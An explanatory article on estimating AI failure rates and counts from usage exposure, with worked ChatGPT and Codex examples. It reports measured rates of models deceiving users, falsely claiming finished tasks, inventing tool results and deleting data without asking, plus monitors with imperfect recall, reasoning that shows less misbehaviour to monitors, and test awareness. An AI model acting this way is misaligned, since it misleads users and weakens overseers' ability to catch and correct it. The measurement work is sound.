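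Chat assistants often don't meet the first two conditions. A new version has different weights, and even an unchanged version may be used differently after a product change. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI began letting free users in the US connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. A failure-free record from September gives very little evidence about how a model handles a user's bank data.

Consecutive versions can also behave differently. In OpenAI's tests of challenging conversations, GPT-6.2 complied with the company's safety policies 91–94% of the time, compared with 77–80% for GPT-6, according to unwire.hk. The failure rate therefore fell from 20–23% to 6–9%, so using the older rate for GPT-6.2 would have overestimated failures in those tests by a factor of two to four. If an update made behaviour worse, the older rate would underestimate failures.

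The older record is more useful when the failure depends on something both versions share, such as the same content filter or the same server software. Statisticians can give it partial credit by multiplying its exposure by a weight w between 0 and 1, a method known as a power prior. If neither version has had a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of

3 / (w × old exposure + new exposure)

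Suppose the old version answered 185 billion messages without a failure, and the new one has passed 100,000 tests.

| Weight on the old record | Upper limit on the new version's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 62 billion |
| 0.001 | 1 in 62 million |
| 0 | 1 in 33,000 |

The limit depends almost entirely on w, and the old record can't show what w should be. Giving even one message in a thousand full credit makes the limit about 1,900 times lower than the tests alone would justify.

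Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), who study software reliability, showed that using the old system's estimated reliability as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even when developers are sure the new version is better. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the old version has a flaw that causes one failure in 1,000 tasks, and a 90% chance that it never fails. The developers know that any such flaw remains in the new version but causes only one failure in 100,000 tasks. The new version then completes 10,000 tasks without a failure.

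Someone who reused the old estimate would conclude that the new version almost certainly doesn't have the flaw, because a flaw with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would very likely have shown up. The correct probability that it has the flaw is still about 9%, because a flaw with a failure rate of one in 100,000 would probably not have shown up yet. The expected number of failures in a billion tasks is about five under the old estimate and about 900 under the correct one.

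Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes crash rates that pool all the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, across many software releases. Rates of rare crashes would be hard to estimate for a single release. To show with 95% confidence that a release has a lower death rate than the US average of 1.10 per 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 273 million miles on it without a death. If they drove 2 million miles a week on a release for eight weeks, they would cover only 16 million.

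But a pooled rate can hide a recent change. If earlier releases had nine crashes in 90 million miles and the latest had five in 10 million, the pooled rate would be 1.4 crashes per 10 million miles, while the latest release's rate would be 5. Pooling is easier to defend when a company also reports recent releases separately, even if those releases' rates are uncertain.

A new version of a chat assistant that handles billions of messages a day soon builds up its own record. A version with 70% of ChatGPT's traffic would pass a billion messages in about eight hours. The predecessor's record therefore matters most before release and for failures that can occur only in a tiny part of traffic.

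### Correcting for failures that nobody notices

For most replies, the only reader is the user, who may not realise that an answer is wrong. A record of 185 billion messages without a known failure is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if someone had checked every reply.

Suppose a share d of failures is noticed and recorded. If the true failure rate is p, recorded failures occur at a rate of d × p. With none recorded in n messages, the rule of three gives d × p ≤ 3/n, so

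p ≤ 3 / (d × n)

Multiplying the limit on the failure rate by n gives 3/d, the largest number of failures compatible with the record. This number doesn't depend on n, so a longer clean record lowers the limit on the rate but not the number of failures that may have gone unnoticed.

| Share of failures noticed | Upper limit on the rate, for 185 billion messages | Failures that could have occurred |
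|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 62 billion | 3 |
| 1% | 1 in 617 million | 300 |
| 0.05% | 1 in 31 million | 6,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 62,000 | 3 million |

A failure enters the record only if a user recognises and reports it and OpenAI traces the report to the correct version, so d, the share of failures recorded, can realistically be small. If users recognise 10% of failures and report 1% of those, and OpenAI correctly traces half of the reports, d is 0.05%. Tracing is harder when a router chooses the model and users don't know which one answered.

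The same correction applies when there are known failures. With 20 recorded cases and a d of 0.05%, the best estimate is 20/0.0005, or 40,000 failures.

The value of d also depends on the type of failure. Fatal road crashes rarely go unnoticed, which makes Waymo's mileage easier to interpret than ChatGPT's message count. A ChatGPT reply that crashes the app is also easy to detect, but slightly wrong medical advice may harm someone who never connects the harm to ChatGPT. If d is zero for a type of failure, the absence of reports puts no upper limit on how often it happens, however much the system is used.

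A provider can estimate d by having people check a random sample of replies and count how many of the failures they find had already been recorded. If failures are rare, the sample may contain none, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate but leaves d unknown. The provider can avoid this problem by planting known failures in the monitoring system, but that tests only whether the system catches failures like the planted ones. The provider would also have to repeat the check for each new model version, because a monitor that caught the previous version's failures could miss new kinds.

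## Building an estimate and carrying it into failure arithmetic

A provider can measure a failure rate without relying on user reports by checking a sample of ordinary replies itself. OpenAI has published several such rates for ChatGPT since GPT-5. An outsider can multiply these rates by an estimated message count to estimate the number of failures, provided both cover the same kind of use.

### Failure rates measured on ChatGPT traffic

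Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI used a monitor to check the hidden reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's reasoning version, and 4.8% of responses from the older o3. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by saying a task was finished when it wasn't.

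In a separate check, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases (its recall). The corrected rate is

flagged rate × precision / recall = 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 2.0%

The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but precision depends on how common deception is in the data. If only half of the flags in ordinary traffic were correct, the rate would be 1.25%.

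OpenAI also found at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 11.6% of those from gpt-5-main, the faster version. Another model with web access graded the responses and agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed.

Williams and colleagues published more detailed rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They had GPT-5 Thinking grade the last response in each of about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. The table compares some of these rates with those for GPT-5.2.

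| Failure | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| States as fact something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 322 |
| Claims to have completed a task when it hasn't | 256 | 259 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65 | 207 |
| Harassment | 56 | 63 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |
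| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 3.7 |

The first row shows how much the definition of failure matters. GPT-5.4's rate of 0.32% is one-fifteenth of gpt-5-thinking's 4.8% rate of major factual errors, probably in large part because the lower rate excludes honest mistakes.

The lowest rates are the least certain. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 100,000, those errors would account for more than a quarter of the self-harm rate but only 0.3% of the rate in the first row. The self-harm rate is also based on at most about 26 cases, so its sampling error is nearly ±40%.

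Rates also change over time. The rate for misstated tool results tripled between the two versions. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more from week to week within one version than between versions, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation. A rate from two weeks in March is therefore only a rough guide to the rate for a whole year.

OpenAI sampled only users who let it use their conversations to improve its models. People who opt out may discuss more sensitive subjects, so their rates for mental health and self-harm could differ.

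Some system cards contain forecasts that are easy to mistake for measurements. Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of its outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. The measured rate was 63.4 per 100,000. OpenAI made similar estimates for GPT-5.5.

### A worked estimate for health answers

Suppose someone wants to know how many of ChatGPT's replies about health contained a major factual error on an average day in late 2026. The unit is one reply, and each message gets about one reply. The estimate covers chat on all plans and model versions but excludes Codex and the API.

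ChatGPT handles an estimated 3.3 to 6.6 billion messages a day, with a central estimate of 4.4 billion. For the at-risk share, meaning messages that need medical facts, the starting point is OpenAI's figure of "more than 5%" for healthcare. The true share could be lower, because some healthcare messages may only concern insurance or appointments. It could also be higher, because OpenAI has also mentioned "billions" of health messages a week, which would imply at least 11% of the July 2025 total. A range of about 1.7% to 15%, a factor of three either side of 5%, allows for both.

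The central failure rate is 4.8%, which was measured for gpt-5-thinking. The rate for the faster gpt-5-main was 11.6%. Newer models probably make fewer errors, and if the 62% reduction that OpenAI found between two later models applied here, the rate would be 1.8%. A factor of 2.5 in either direction from 4.8% covers most of the range from 1.8% to 11.6%.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
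| Messages a day | 3.3 billion | 4.4 billion | 6.6 billion |
| Share about health | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
| Health replies a day | 55 million | 220 million | 990 million |
| Share with a major error | 1.9% | 4.8% | 12% |
| Health replies with a major error a day | 1 million | 10.6 million | 119 million |

The central estimate assumes that replies about health contain errors as often as replies on other subjects. It also counts errors rather than injuries, since many readers will ignore a wrong claim or check it elsewhere.

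This calculation needs the at-risk share because it treats the 4.8% as a rate per health reply. The denominator of the self-harm rate, 3.7 per 100,000, already includes every response, whatever the subject. Multiplying that rate by the 0.05% of messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts would apply the at-risk share twice and make the result 2,000 times too low.

### Combining the uncertainties

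The low and high columns assume that every input is wrong in the same direction at once, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. When quantities are multiplied, their uncertainties are easiest to express as factors. If the true value of input i probably lies within a factor f_i of its estimate, the combined factor is

F = exp(√(Σ (ln f_i)²))

The number of health replies depends on the number of users, the messages per user and the health share. Reasonable uncertainty factors are 1.05 for users, 1.5 for messages per user and 3 for the health share. The formula combines these into a factor of 3.2, while multiplying them gives 4.7. Using 3.2, the range is about 68 to 710 million health replies a day.

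The health share accounts for most of this uncertainty, so better data on the other inputs would hardly help:

| Improvement | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| Exact number of users | 3.2 |
| Exact number of messages per user | 3.0 |
| Health share known to within a factor of 1.5 | 1.8 |

Running a classifier on a random sample of messages would narrow the estimate much more than an exact user count from OpenAI, which would make no noticeable difference.

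Including the factor of 2.5 for the failure rate raises the combined factor to 4.4. The central estimate is then 10.6 million replies a day with a major error, and the range is about 2.4 to 47 million. The upper end is much further from the central estimate than the lower end, so the average over all possibilities is higher than the central estimate. If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value and the errors follow a log-normal distribution, the average is about 14 million.

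The errors in the message count and the health share may not be independent. If people now send more messages than estimated because they use ChatGPT for casual chat, the health share is probably lower than estimated, and the two errors partly cancel. If the extra messages are mostly about health, both inputs are too low and the range should be wider than the formula suggests.

### A coding agent with an unknown number of runs

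The same calculation can't be completed for Codex, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many runs or prompts Codex handles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does include a failure rate. OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last turn of each, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

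Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Allowing only for sampling error, Astra's rate could be between about 0.043% and 0.088%. OpenAI tested only one turn per task, so these figures are closer to rates per prompt than rates per run.

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. If each sent at least one prompt a week and 0.063% of prompts led to severe flags, there would be at least 3,100 severe flags a week. If each sent 20 prompts, there would be 63,000. Both figures assume that the rate measured inside OpenAI applies to customers, but OpenAI warns that its results don't directly measure safety outside the company, where people give Codex different tasks.

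Other conclusions don't require the total. Someone who sends 20 prompts a week would have about a 48% chance of at least one severe flag in a year, if prompts are independent. Replacing Sol with Astra would reduce severe flags unless the number of prompts more than doubled. Neither model received a severity 4 flag, the level for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such flags is about one in 18,000 prompts.

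These results depend on the monitor being equally good at catching misbehaviour by both models. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the improvement would disappear.

Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol. That makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the difference, although a model can be aware of a test without writing it down.

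### Forecasting from a small test

Sometimes a test contains no failures at all. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such failures by measuring how close each test query comes to causing one. They call each query's own failure probability its elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many responses or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.
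2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, and convert it back into a probability, Q(n).

Q(n) is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, these values tend towards one of three shapes. One of these shapes, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is nearly straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues assumed that shape and tested the forecasts against larger sets of queries.

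The researchers' main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

The Gumbel method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of its forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

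Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under different standing instructions. In that test, the forecast of the highest probability was off by only 0.05 on average. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

An error in the assumed number of queries has a modest effect on Q(n), because the fitted line implies

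−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

for positive constants C and k. For example, suppose the line gives a highest probability of one in a million among 100 queries and one in 100,000 among 1,000.

| Queries | Forecast highest probability |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.13% |
| 1 billion | 2.1% |
| 2 billion | 2.6% |
| 10 billion | 4.0% |

Doubling the volume from 1 billion raises the forecast by about a quarter, and a tenfold increase nearly doubles it. A small error in the test changes the forecast more. If the value for 1,000 queries had been one in 160,000 instead of one in 100,000, the forecast for 1 billion would be 0.6% instead of 2.1%. The forecast also requires a millionfold extrapolation, from 1,000 queries to 1 billion, but Jones and colleagues tested the method only up to about a thousandfold.

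The expected number of failures is more sensitive to volume than the chance of at least one failure, because it grows in proportion to the volume, n. If the expected number is 0.1, doubling the volume raises the chance of at least one failure from about 10% to 18%. If the expected number is already 3, doubling the volume raises that chance only from 95% to 99.8%.

As with other misuse rates, n should count only attempts. If one ChatGPT message in 10 million were an attempt to get instructions for a nerve agent, there would be about 440 attempts a day. This at-risk share could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so it is again the weakest input.

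### From reported incidents back to a rate

We can also start from known incidents and divide their number by the exposure to get a rate. Suppose news reports and court filings in one year describe 12 people who came to harm after following a wrong health answer from ChatGPT. At 220 million health replies a day, ChatGPT gave about 80 billion that year, so the rate of reported harm is one in 6.7 billion replies.

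The true rate is at least that high if the exposure estimate is right and all 12 cases are genuine, because unreported cases can only add to the numerator. If the exposure estimate is too low, the calculated rate is too high, so a cautious lower limit should use the top of the exposure range, 710 million replies a day, which gives one in 22 billion. The limit should also allow for chance, since 12 reports in one year are compatible with a long-run average of about six a year.

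Some reports may also be wrong or duplicate others. If three of the 12 cases turn out to be unrelated to ChatGPT, the calculation should use nine.

The 10.6 million daily health replies with a major error would add up to about 3.9 billion a year, with one reported injury for every 320 million errors. This ratio can't show whether nearly all errors are harmless or nearly all injuries go unreported.

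A measured failure rate can show how incomplete public reports are. If Thinking models answered 100 million messages a day, GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would mean 3,700 unsafe replies about self-harm a day, or 1.35 million a year. If ten of that year's replies became public, the share reported would be one in 135,000. That share might help estimate how often a similar failure happens when only reports of it exist, but serious injuries are probably much more likely to become public than bad replies that hurt nobody.

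Changes in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. The number of reports equals exposure times the failure rate times the share of failures that get reported, so it can double because use doubled, because the model got worse or because journalists started looking for failures. If messages and reports both doubled in a year, the failure rate may not have changed.

### An exposure statement

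Anyone who publishes or uses a failure estimate can prevent many of these mistakes by describing the exposure in a fixed form. The table shows this form filled in for the health example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Replies about health, one per message |
| Period | An average day in late 2026 |
| Scope | ChatGPT chat, all plans, worldwide |
| Version | All versions in service |
| Exclusions | API, Codex and other agents |
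| Source | OpenAI's weekly user count and health share; messages per user from the ChatGPT usage study |
| Date | Users: late 2026; health share: early 2026; messages per user: July 2025 |
| Range | 220 million, probably between 68 and 710 million |

The full estimate can be written as: "ChatGPT gave about 220 million replies about health per day in late 2026 (range 68 to 710 million), across all plans and versions but excluding the API and agents, based on OpenAI figures from July 2025 to late 2026." The failure rate needs its own unit, version and date beside it. Here the rate comes from gpt-5-thinking in August 2025, so readers can see that it is more than a year older than the usage estimate.
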